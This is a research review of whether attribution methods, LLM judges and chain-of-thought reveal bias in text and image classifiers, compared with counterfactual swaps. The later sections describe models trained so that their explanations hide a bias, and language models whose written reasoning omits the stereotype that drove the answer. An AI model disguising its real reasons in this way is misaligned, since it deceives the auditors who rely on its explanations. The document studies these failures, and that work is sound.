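
Abusive posts often name the group they attack, so a hate speech classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred between Black Africans, which a BERT classifier labelled as hate speech. An explanation ought to expose this fault, because a moderator who saw that the score came mostly from the word "black" would know what had gone wrong.

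In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether such explanations can be used to identify biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models and help train fairer ones. They used comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Each comment mentioned only one group: Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They excluded comments with slurs because a classifier can reasonably treat a slur as evidence of toxicity.

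They tested five models, all since superseded. BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design, learned the task from labelled comments. The chat models Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were given the task in a prompt. The chat models were less accurate. On comments about race in Civil Comments, BERT was right 78% of the time, Qwen3-4B 70% and Qwen3-8B 59%. The researchers also made versions of each model with standard methods for reducing bias, using six training methods for BERT and RoBERTa and three prompts for the chat models.

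For each prediction, the study measured sensitive token reliance, which is the attribution score on the word that names the group. It calculated this score with 16 variants of attribution methods, including attention, occlusion, KernelSHAP and several gradient-based methods.

### Which scores flag biased predictions

A useful warning score should be high when a counterfactual swap would change the prediction a lot. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness for each combination of group and predicted label, such as comments about Black people that the model classified as toxic, and averaged the absolute values. Even random scores would average slightly above zero on this measure, so a result of 0.02 means essentially no relationship.

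Occlusion worked best on BERT. For race, its correlation with unfairness was 0.62, or 0.66 when the researchers ignored whether the word pushed the prediction up or down. On Qwen3-4B, the best methods combined gradients with the L2 norm and had correlations of about 0.32. The table shows that the results depend heavily on how one combines the scores for the numbers in a word's embedding. DeepLift compares the model's activations with those for a neutral input.

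| Method | BERT: L2 norm | BERT: mean | Qwen3-4B: L2 norm | Qwen3-4B: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| DeepLift | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Wang and colleagues think the mean does badly because it depends on getting the direction of a word's effect right. Averaging also lets opposite effects cancel out. If a word's embedding had only two numbers, with scores of 0.3 and −0.3, the mean would be zero and the L2 norm 0.42. The L2 norm ignores the direction of the effect, as does individual unfairness.

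Two more methods confirm that faithfulness is a poor guide to how well a method detects bias. On BERT, DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the layers, had the highest comprehensiveness (16.1), but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Occlusion without the sign had the highest correlation but a comprehensiveness of just 0.8. Ignoring the sign means that some words ranked as most important count against the prediction, so deleting the top words may leave the prediction almost unchanged.

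The same methods generally did well on the other groups, on Jigsaw, and in a smaller test on tweet sentiment. Correlations were lower in models trained with counterfactual data augmentation, which had little unfairness left to detect.

However, the signal is much weaker in the chat model. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, is about 44% for the best method on BERT and 10% for the best on Qwen3-4B. Someone who reviewed only the Qwen3-4B predictions with high scores would miss some predictions that a swap would change and check some that it would not.

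### What an explanation adds to a swap

Computing sensitive token reliance requires a list of words that name the groups. With the same list, one can instead swap those words and measure individual unfairness directly. Wang and colleagues judge the explanations by how well they agree with the results of the swap, so an explanation can at best match those results.

Explanations don't save time either. On Qwen3-4B, attention scores, which need only one run of the model, took 0.11 seconds per comment, and gradients took about twice as long. Swapping the race or gender mentioned in a comment needs one extra run, so it should be faster than computing gradients. Occluding a single word also needs one extra run, so it takes about as long as a swap.

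Explanations have an advantage over word swaps when the list of group words is incomplete. A swap has to change every word that signals the group, or it produces sentences such as "she is a good father". In one experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the classifier's reliance on pronouns alone, such as "he" and "her", but computed unfairness by swapping the full list of 222 words per gender. The explanations detected bias almost as well as before. A useful follow-up would test whether swapping only the pronouns also works.

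If a filter gives a higher toxicity score to any comment that mentions a religion, whichever one it is, occlusion can also reveal this fault, while swaps miss it. Wang and colleagues measure success by agreement with the swap, so their test counts such a case against occlusion. Like a swap, occlusion compares two outputs, so catching this fault requires no access to the model's internals.

Explanations can help to write the list of identity words. Kennedy and colleagues trained a simple classifier that gives every word a fixed weight, looked through the words with the highest weights for hate speech, and picked out 25 that identify groups, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual". They didn't have to guess in advance which groups the classifier would mistreat, although they still had to recognise which words identified groups.

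### Asking a language model whether a prediction is biased

A language model can also act as a judge. Wang and colleagues took Qwen3-4B's predictions for 4,000 comments about race and asked both Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, whether stereotypes or biases had influenced each prediction. In a second version, the judge listed the five words that had most influenced the prediction, and the researchers checked whether any of them named a racial group.

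For comparison, they ranked the predictions by gradient score (with the L2 norm) and flagged the top half. The table gives the average individual unfairness in percentage points. The five-word rows add up to slightly less than 4,000.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Unfairness of flagged predictions | Unfairness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked directly | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
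| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient score | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged predictions that were much fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the predictions it flagged account for only about 17% of the total unfairness, compared with 98% for those flagged by the gradient score. This is partly because the gradient score flagged five times as many predictions, but those predictions were also more unfair on average.

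The gap between 5.02 and 0.09 may partly reflect the model's confidence. When a classifier is almost fully confident, gradients shrink towards zero, and so does the effect of a swap. A high gradient score may indicate an uncertain prediction as much as one that depends on race. Wang and colleagues also tried normalising the attribution scores and found that the raw scores worked best, which fits this interpretation. Flagging the least confident predictions would show how much of the result could be obtained without attribution scores.

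A stronger judge might do better, but it would still have to guess from the comment and the answer how the classifier would have scored a different version of the comment. Individual unfairness is a property of the classifier, and two classifiers can give the same label to the same comment for different reasons.

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) points out that judges can also be biased. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* that spelling can mislead judges too. They gave four judges 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two employees lacked stamina, and asked whether each answer favoured one person, the other or neither. They then added typos or informal spelling, or removed punctuation.

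At realistic levels of noise, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts, while the older Llama 3.1 8B changed between 4% and 12%. Three of the four judges changed significantly more verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people than the reverse. Ryu and colleagues did not check which verdicts were correct. But online comments often contain typos, so a weak judge could report more bias in a badly spelled comment than in a correctly spelled one with the same content.

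### Choosing the fairest model

Wang and colleagues tested whether a developer could find the fairest of several versions of a classifier by comparing their average reliance on group words. They used seven versions of BERT and RoBERTa and four of each chat model. They computed each version's average reliance using a small validation set, with 500 comments each for race and gender and 200 for religion, and checked whether it predicted that version's individual unfairness on separate test comments.

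The alternative was to measure individual unfairness directly on the same validation comments, and no explanation method consistently matched this. For the chat models, the direct measurement ranked the versions in exactly the right order. It was also better at identifying the fairest version and usually took less computation. Wang and colleagues advise against using explanations to choose models.

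They suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's prediction is divided among the words of a text, so a score of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in two versions of the model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found that attribution methods can also favour particular words or positions in a text, and that the pattern differed between the two models they compared. This does less harm when one ranks predictions from a single model, because it affects all the scores.

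Neither approach could predict the gaps between groups. Each version's gaps in accuracy, false positives and false negatives on the test comments were no more related to its validation results than chance would produce, even when the researchers measured the gaps directly. The small samples may explain this. If a validation set contains 100 toxic comments about each of two groups and the classifier misses 30% of them, chance alone would typically move the gap between the groups by about 6 points. Choosing a model by its error rates requires more comments, with or without explanations.

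### Training a classifier to rely less on group words

Kennedy and colleagues introduced the idea of using a hate speech classifier's explanations to repair it. They wanted BERT to stop treating identity words as hateful in themselves but still use them in context, since "black" matters in a sentence that calls Black people backward.

Their explanation method, Sampling and Occlusion, measures a word's effect apart from its context. A language model replaces the neighbouring words with plausible alternatives, and the method masks the word in each new version and averages the change in the score:

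$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \text{ without } w)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and the average runs over the alternative contexts. If masking "Muslim" lowers the hate score in all kinds of sentences, $\phi$ is high. The training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in S} \phi(w)^2$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual error on the labelled posts, $S$ is the set of identity words in the post, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

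The researchers trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain identity words. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Version of BERT | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
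| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 |
| Weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 |
| Strong penalty ($\alpha = 1$) | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 |

The strong penalty cut false alarms on news articles from 22% to 10%. Deleting the identity words cut them almost as much, but the classifier then caught fewer hateful posts. After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance, while dehumanising words such as "infection" and "poisoned" rose. The test does not show whether the remaining errors affected different groups equally.

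Wang and colleagues examined that question. Their loss has the same form, with a penalty on the average reliance on group words:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa with several attribution methods. For each fairness measure, they tried five values of $\alpha$ and kept the value that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data. The improvements on different measures may therefore come from different models.

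The gap in false negatives shrank substantially for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness fell for race, the gap in accuracy shrank for gender, and all the group gaps shrank for religion. Most methods reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. Attention and gradient times input with the L2 norm gave the most reliable results.

The exact figures for integrated gradients and race, in percentage points, show that not every measure improved. Each row describes the models chosen for that measure.

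| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Penalty on the mean | Penalty on the L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negatives | 8.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Gap in false positives | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Accuracy was 79.0% for ordinary BERT and between 77.7% and 78.6% for the others. The large gap in missed abuse became much smaller, while the two small gaps grew. Individual unfairness, the measure most closely related to reliance on group words, fell only a little. Some of the published unrounded figures are identical for different measures, which may be a copying error.

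Counterfactual data augmentation, which uses no explanations, reduced individual unfairness much more than the penalty did. It lowered the measure for every group type in every version of BERT and RoBERTa, on both datasets. But it widened BERT's racial gap in false negatives, which the penalty narrowed. The two methods seem to have different strengths, so a developer has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more.

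Combining augmentation with a penalty on gradient times input looks promising. It reduced average individual unfairness for race to 0.001 points, compared with about 0.5 for augmentation alone and 1.5 for the penalty alone. Wang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the published results for such combinations cover only individual unfairness. A classifier that gave every comment the same score would also have no individual unfairness, so judging the result requires figures for accuracy and group gaps.

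### Does the penalty hide the bias?

Training a model to have harmless-looking explanations may just make its bias harder to see. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) set out to show this in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*. They used small neural networks that predict outcomes such as income or credit risk from tables of data, and added a penalty on the gradient for a sensitive feature such as gender or race. According to six attribution methods, the feature then hardly mattered. Yet the penalty made some networks fairer and others less fair, and barely changed the fairness of the rest.

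One reason is that a gradient measures only the slope at one point. Suppose a network represents gender as 0 or 1 and gives a loan applicant a score of 0.4 at 0 and 0.7 at 1. If the score curve is flat near 0 and 1 but steep in between, the gradient is zero for every real applicant, even though changing the applicant's gender moves the score by 0.3. Dimanov and colleagues found that their altered networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that the altered networks still used that feature. Swapping the feature's value and comparing the scores would detect this kind of concealment.

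A model that actually ignores gender can also be unfair. In another example from the paper, two men and one woman deserve a loan. The model bases its decisions on a different feature, so its reliance on gender is zero, but it approves 100% of the deserving men and 0% of the deserving women.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why their results were better than those of Dimanov and colleagues. They chose the penalty's strength by measuring fairness, whereas Dimanov and colleagues used one fixed strength, chosen for low attribution and similar predictions. When they checked whether explanations could still reveal bias, they looked at the correlation between reliance and unfairness, while Dimanov and colleagues looked at the size of the scores. A penalty can shrink all the scores without changing which predictions have the highest ones. The studies also used very different models and data,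 which could explain some of the disagreement.

Wang and colleagues' repair worked because they tried several strengths, measured fairness directly for each, and kept the best. A developer who lowers the reliance score and assumes that fairness will follow is in a situation closer to the one Dimanov and colleagues studied.

Wang and colleagues also retested BERT models after training them to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most methods with the L2 norm still flagged unfair predictions about as well as before. Attention became much less informative, especially when the training penalised attention. Integrated gradients also got worse when the penalty used a gradient method. An auditor should therefore avoid checking a debiased model with the method used to debias it. A swap avoids this problem because the penalty does not act on it directly.

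### Better explanations do not make fairer models

Some researchers train classifiers to give better explanations, hoping that this will also make them fairer. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to focus its attention on the words that human annotators had marked as hateful. On a scale from 0 to 1, its attention then matched the annotators' choices with a score of 0.54, compared with 0.22 for the best earlier model.

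The fairness results were mixed. The model was better than ordinary BERT at telling abuse of a group from harmless posts that mention no group (0.84 against 0.76, where 1 is perfect), but worse at telling abusive from harmless posts when both mention a group (0.71 against 0.76). However, the figures for ordinary BERT come from earlier work. When Eilertsen and colleagues varied the strength of the attention training in their own model, from none to ten times the normal amount, the second score stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, so the training seems to have had almost no effect on it.

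Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, found a similar separation outside hate speech. They trained RoBERTa to identify medical workers' occupations from short biographies and to predict which human right a state had violated in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They compared five methods meant to improve fairness with three meant to improve explanations. The explanation methods make a model select part of the text and predict from that part alone, so the explanation is faithful by design.

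Across all the methods, Brandl and colleagues found no sign that better explanations went with fairer predictions. In the biographies, the fairest method cut the gap in F1 between men and women from 2.0 to 1.0 points, but its explanations agreed slightly less with human annotations. In the court cases, one explanation method raised agreement with human annotations from 49% to 57%, while the gap between Eastern European and other states grew from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The gaps are small and come from averages of three training runs, so these individual differences mean little. The study compared explanation quality with fairness, which is a different question from whether a developer can use explanations to find bias.

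In another experiment, the researchers made the bias extreme by training on biographies in which all nurses and psychologists were women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. The ordinary model then had an F1 score of 0 for male nurses and 15 for female surgeons. Attribution scores helped explain this, because in most of the models trained on this data, "she" and "Mrs" counted towards nurse and "he" counted against it. The F1 scores had already revealed the bias, but the attribution scores suggested how to reduce it. When they replaced names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones, F1 rose to 62 for male nurses and 69 for female surgeons.

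The same remedy, neutralising the gender words, failed on the real biographies. It made gender harder to detect in the model's internal representations, lowering a probe's accuracy from 93% to 65%, but the F1 gap between men and women grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points.

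## Biases nobody suspected, and explanations that are less accurate for one gender

The researchers studying hate speech classifiers had lists of group words, so they could measure bias directly with counterfactual swaps. Explanations would be more valuable if they revealed a bias that nobody had thought to test for. They would also have to work equally well for every group, because an explanation that is less accurate for women could hide errors about women.

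### Models with a planted fault

It is hard to test whether an explanation reveals unsuspected faults in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which faults the model has. So Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers with known faults for *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). One classifier sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, another graded arthritis from X-rays of knees, and a third recognised dog breeds. For each one, they added a false cue to the training images of one class. For example, they put a hospital's tag on every X-ray of a child at the stage before puberty. The other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

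To check that a model relied on the cue, they took images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the target class $c$. They then added the cue and counted how many images moved to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

Models counted as faulty if they scored above 0.85 and as normal if they scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. This score works like a counterfactual swap, so anyone who suspects the tag can detect the fault without an explanation.

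Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution, which here scores pixels instead of words. They used four methods based on gradients.
- Concept activation, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept such as "wrist". The user collects images that show the concept, and the method finds a direction in the model's activations that separates them from other images.
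- Training point ranking, which estimates which training images most influenced a prediction.

All of these methods depend on the user's choices. An attribution map can highlight the tag only if the user picks an X-ray that has one and asks about the class the tag predicts. Concept activation tests only the concepts someone has thought of. When the researchers tested bones and joints but not the tag, the scores of the faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Training point ranking returns tagged images if the user starts with a tagged image, but the user still has to notice what the images have in common.

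The attribution methods did better when the researchers knew which bias to look for. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. On the hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the methods did poorly at revealing the blur, even though the researchers knew about it.

The maps for normal models also highlighted the tag, although those models did not use it. Their similarity to the ideal map for a faulty model was between 0.46 and 0.61. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound model.

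The similarity scores don't fully support the paper's conclusion about unknown cues. The researchers compared the maps of faulty and normal models on X-rays without the tag, reasoning that similar maps would give a user no warning. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. But two separately trained models may produce different maps for many reasons, and a user who has only one model can't make the comparison.

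A study tested the methods in practice with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible false cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
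|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. Even without a warning, people who saw attribution maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, so the explanations may have raised some doubts.

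### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They first criticised the similarity measures, noting that maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, barely below the 1.000 for perfect maps.

Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each false cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell whether a model was faulty. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

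| Explanation | First set of shapes | Second set of shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Training point ranking | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The ranges cover three cues: a small square, a stripe and random noise. On the second set, the classifier identified faulty models from attribution maps at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no cue and belonged to an unaffected class. People could not see anything unusual in those maps.

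However, the cue was unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier had been trained on 70 models with the same fault it had to detect. An auditor usually has one model and no collection of faulty ones to compare it with. An auditor who could build such a collection would already know the cue, and could add it to some images and see whether the predictions changed.

### From images to text

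Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a similar test of attribution methods on text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). According to Adebayo and colleagues, the test showed that a method's success depends on the task, the type of false cue and the dataset. No method can therefore be assumed to work on a new problem.

Balkır and colleagues pointed out that results for text also depend on the user's choices. A group name is like the hospital tag, because a reader can spot it once it is highlighted. Dialect and writing style are more like the blur, because they run through the whole text. Even a highlighted word may mean nothing to the reader, like "husband" in the nursing notes. Nobody has shown that the failure rates for images also apply to text.

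Swaps have the same limit, because an expert generally has to decide what to alter, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). *UNMASK* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose patterns that a text classifier might be relying on, then tests whether removing them changes the predictions.

### When the explanation has the wrong vocabulary

An explanation can miss a bias even when the researchers know it might be there. In *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025) planted biases in a set of chest X-rays. They used CLIP, a general vision-language model, and UniMedCLIP, which learned from medical images. Both models represent images and words in a shared space, so a picture of a dog lies close to the word "dog".

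The explanation method comes from Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*. It works in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the image embeddings to separate X-rays that show an enlarged heart from those that don't. Its weights form a vector $\beta$.
2. Approximate that vector by a weighted sum of word embeddings $t_w$, using a fixed list of words:

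$$\beta \approx \sum_w c_w\, t_w$$

3. Read the weights $c_w$. A positive weight means that the word points towards the disease.

Bertolini and colleagues first blurred the X-rays of one class or changed their brightness. CLIP responded to the brightness change through the word "dark", and UniMedCLIP through "bright". When the images were blurred, CLIP gave more weight to "blurred", but UniMedCLIP barely reacted.

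They then changed the balance of the sexes in steps of 5%, 15% and 25%, so that men were overrepresented among patients with enlarged hearts and women among the others. With each step, the weight of "male" should have risen and the weight of "female" should have fallen. Instead, both weights barely changed, and "female" generally had the higher weight, the opposite of the planted bias.

The classifiers may have ignored the patients' sex, in which case the explanation was right. Bertolini and colleagues think it more likely that the method failed. When they used it to pick out the X-rays most typical of "male" and "female", the choices matched the patients' recorded sex poorly. Both models also tended to place X-rays closer to "male" than to "female", whatever the patient's sex. The words apparently don't match how the models represent sex in an X-ray.

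These checks concern the meaning of the words and don't establish whether the classifiers used sex. Comparing error rates for men and women on a balanced set of X-rays would have been more informative.

### Comparing explanations of male and female sentences

An explanation method may also work for one group and fail for another. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical system that gives a man and a woman with identical symptoms the same wrong diagnosis. If the explanation exposes the mistake only in the woman's case, the doctor may trust the man's diagnosis.

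The researchers tested six attribution methods for such differences: LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients. They used five language models, which were BERT, the smaller TinyBERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa, a model that Meta trained on text with altered gender words. All are small by current standards, with at most 355 million parameters.

Seven measures assessed explanation quality. Four concerned faithfulness: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and "soft" versions of both that hide part of each word's embedding instead of deleting words. Two measured complexity, meaning whether the explanation concentrates on a few words. The last measured sensitivity, meaning how much the explanation changes after a small change to the input.

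Most of the texts were pairs of sentences that differed only in gender words, such as "he" and "she". In one set, GECO, the models had to identify the gender of either the whole sentence or its subject. In another, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models had to decide whether a sentence expressed a stereotype. Dhaini and colleagues also used short texts made from records in COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting reoffending.

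They expressed the difference between male and female scores in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar x_M - \bar x_F}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_F^2)/2}}$$

Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the genders, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. That threshold is low, because if the scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.2 means that a random sentence from the higher-scoring gender scores higher than a random one from the other only about 56% of the time. Some differences were far larger. On GECO, the comprehensiveness of LIME explanations for BERT differed by an average of 1.46 standard deviations.

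The frequency of these larger differences ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for a version that multiplies them by the input again. This frequency varied more between datasets, as the table shows for the complexity and sensitivity measures.

| Dataset | Gini index (complexity) | Sparsity (complexity) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECO | 53% | 42% | 85% |
| Stereotypes | 54% | 30% | 42% |
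| COMPAS | 38% | 27% | 45% |

Neither gender consistently got better explanations. On GECO, comprehensiveness was usually higher for female sentences. On COMPAS, BERT's comprehensiveness was higher for women, while TinyBERT's was higher for men.

Comparing the models' accuracy would not have revealed these differences. BERT correctly identified 99.6% of male and 99.1% of female sentences in the easier version of GECO. Someone who relies on attributions would therefore have to check their quality separately for each group.

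### Are the explanation methods to blame?

Biased training text could have caused the differences, so Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone. This dataset has equal numbers of male and female sentences, which are identical apart from the gender words. More than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference. The researchers concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity.

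For the faithfulness measures, there is another possible cause. When the gender words disappear from a GECO pair, the two sentences become identical, and the model has to give both the same answer. Suppose it is 99% sure of the correct gender in the original sentences, but gives the sentence without gender words an 80% probability of being male. Even if the explanation correctly marks the gender words in both sentences, the comprehensiveness scores are very different:

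- male sentence: 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19
- female sentence: 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79

The gap comes from the model's guess about a sentence with no gender in it. Balanced training data don't guarantee that this guess will be 50%, because the model never sees such sentences in training. This would also fit Dhaini and colleagues' observation that the direction of the faithfulness gap depended more on the model than on the explanation method. This explanation can't account for the differences in complexity, which they measured without deleting any words.

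Other parts of the design limit the conclusions. The COMPAS records are not paired, so the 4,997 men and 1,175 women may differ in their criminal histories as well as their gender. RoBERTa predicted the same outcome for everyone in this dataset, so there was little to explain. Dhaini and colleagues nonetheless take its fewer disparities there as a sign that larger models might help. For some models, repeated runs on the stereotype sentences gave identical effect sizes, so the 5,040 results are not all independent.

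The study shows that explanation scores often differ between male and female texts. It doesn't show how often such a difference would lead someone to miss a biased prediction, and it tested only gender.

### Can an explanation certify a fair process?

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue more broadly that no method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's decision process is fair, however good the method becomes.

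They define fairness in terms of explanations. Take people who are identical in every feature relevant to the task, $x_{\text{rel}}$, but belong to different groups, $a$ and $b$. Their explanations $E$ should have the same distribution:

$$P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, A = a) = P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, A = b)$$

Popoola and Sheppard then compare a fair model with an unfair one that gives the same output on every input the explanation method tests. LIME, SHAP and occlusion use only those outputs, so they explain both models in the same way, even though the unfair model may treat groups differently on other inputs. Popoola and Sheppard also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that a developer can make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

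The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the auditor has no access to the model's internals, so the argument doesn't cover gradients or probes. The second is that "certify" means to guarantee fairness for any possible model, which most tests can't do. The third is that the explanation method misses the inputs on which the model is unfair.

That last assumption is the weakest. The formal claim covers explanations for all inputs, but the proof sketch covers only explanations for the inputs the method tries. Two models with the same explanation for every person would either both satisfy the definition or both violate it, because the definition depends only on explanations.

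Popoola and Sheppard give a second, causal argument. Real records show each person in only one group, so an auditor who has only records can't tell how the model would have treated the same person in another. If the auditor can run the model, they can change the person's group and look at the result. Popoola and Sheppard themselves list such counterfactual individuals as a way to detect violations.

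Changing the inputs can even expose different rules that happen to give the same result. Consider an invented lender that scores loan applicants as follows, with income and debt in units of $10,000:

- men: 10 + 3 × income − debt
- women: 25 + 2 × income − 2 × debt

An applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 5 gets 35 points under either rule, so swapping the gender changes nothing. If the auditor raises the debt to 10 and repeats the swap, a man gets 30 points and a woman 25. The outputs alone now show that the lender penalises debt more heavily in women.

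A test like this can prove that a model treats the genders differently, but it can provide only statistical evidence that a model doesn't. If swapping the gender changes none of the predictions for 300 texts drawn at random from real use, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change the prediction for fewer than 1% of such texts, provided the auditor tested the same system that people use.

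Popoola and Sheppard's causal objection is stronger for proxies, which stay the same when an auditor swaps only the gender. To decide which proxies should change too, the auditor needs assumptions about how gender affects them, which the auditor can't get from the model's outputs.

Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs also can't tell whether it ignores gender or adds five points for men and subtracts them in a later step. Finding out requires access to the model's internals, although the difference would not affect any applicant's score.

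## Biases that a model's written reasoning leaves out

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, can reveal a bias only if it mentions the factor that changed the decision. It seems to be the easiest explanation to check for bias, because reading it requires no access to the model's internals and no list of group words.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's written reasoning may leave out a bias that influenced its answer. One experiment adapted questions from *BBQ* (2021), a benchmark that describes two people from different social groups and asks a question that a stereotype might seem to answer. The descriptions give too little information to decide, so the correct answer is "unknown". Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about the two people, such as what each was doing or saying. A model that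 chose someone because of a stereotype could then give the evidence as its reason.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Asked 100 times, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders but kept the ages and skills the same, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. One praised the younger woman's problem-solving, while another praised the older woman's life experience. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, and the preference for the woman becomes clear only after the swap.

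Matton and colleagues also reran Turpin's task on 30 questions with three models. They changed one factor at a time to measure its effect on the answers, and counted how often the models' explanations mentioned it. One question asks which of two men helping at a bake sale is "generally incompetent", a rich man or a low-income man. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had the largest effect (0.64 on a scale where zero means none), but the explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned the men's tasks, which had almost no effect (0.03).

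Part of that hidden effect was that GPT-4o became more cautious when the question mentioned wealth. It almost always declined to choose and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. The question was no clearer without that information, but the model then often picked the man who was asking for help.

Older models usually left such biases out of their written reasoning. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports a manual review of 1,040 answers biased by a cue, such as a suggested answer. For most kinds of cue, the reasoning never mentioned the cue.

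Sometimes the reasoning does state the bias. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found cases where a model justified its answer mainly by repeating a stereotype. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared bias in five small models' reasoning with bias in their answers, and found correlations below 0.6 for every type of bias. However, they counted every wrong answer as biased, which may have weakened the correlation. Adding unbiased reasoning to the prompt made the answers fairer, so written reasoning can influence a decision even if it doesn't fully explain that decision.

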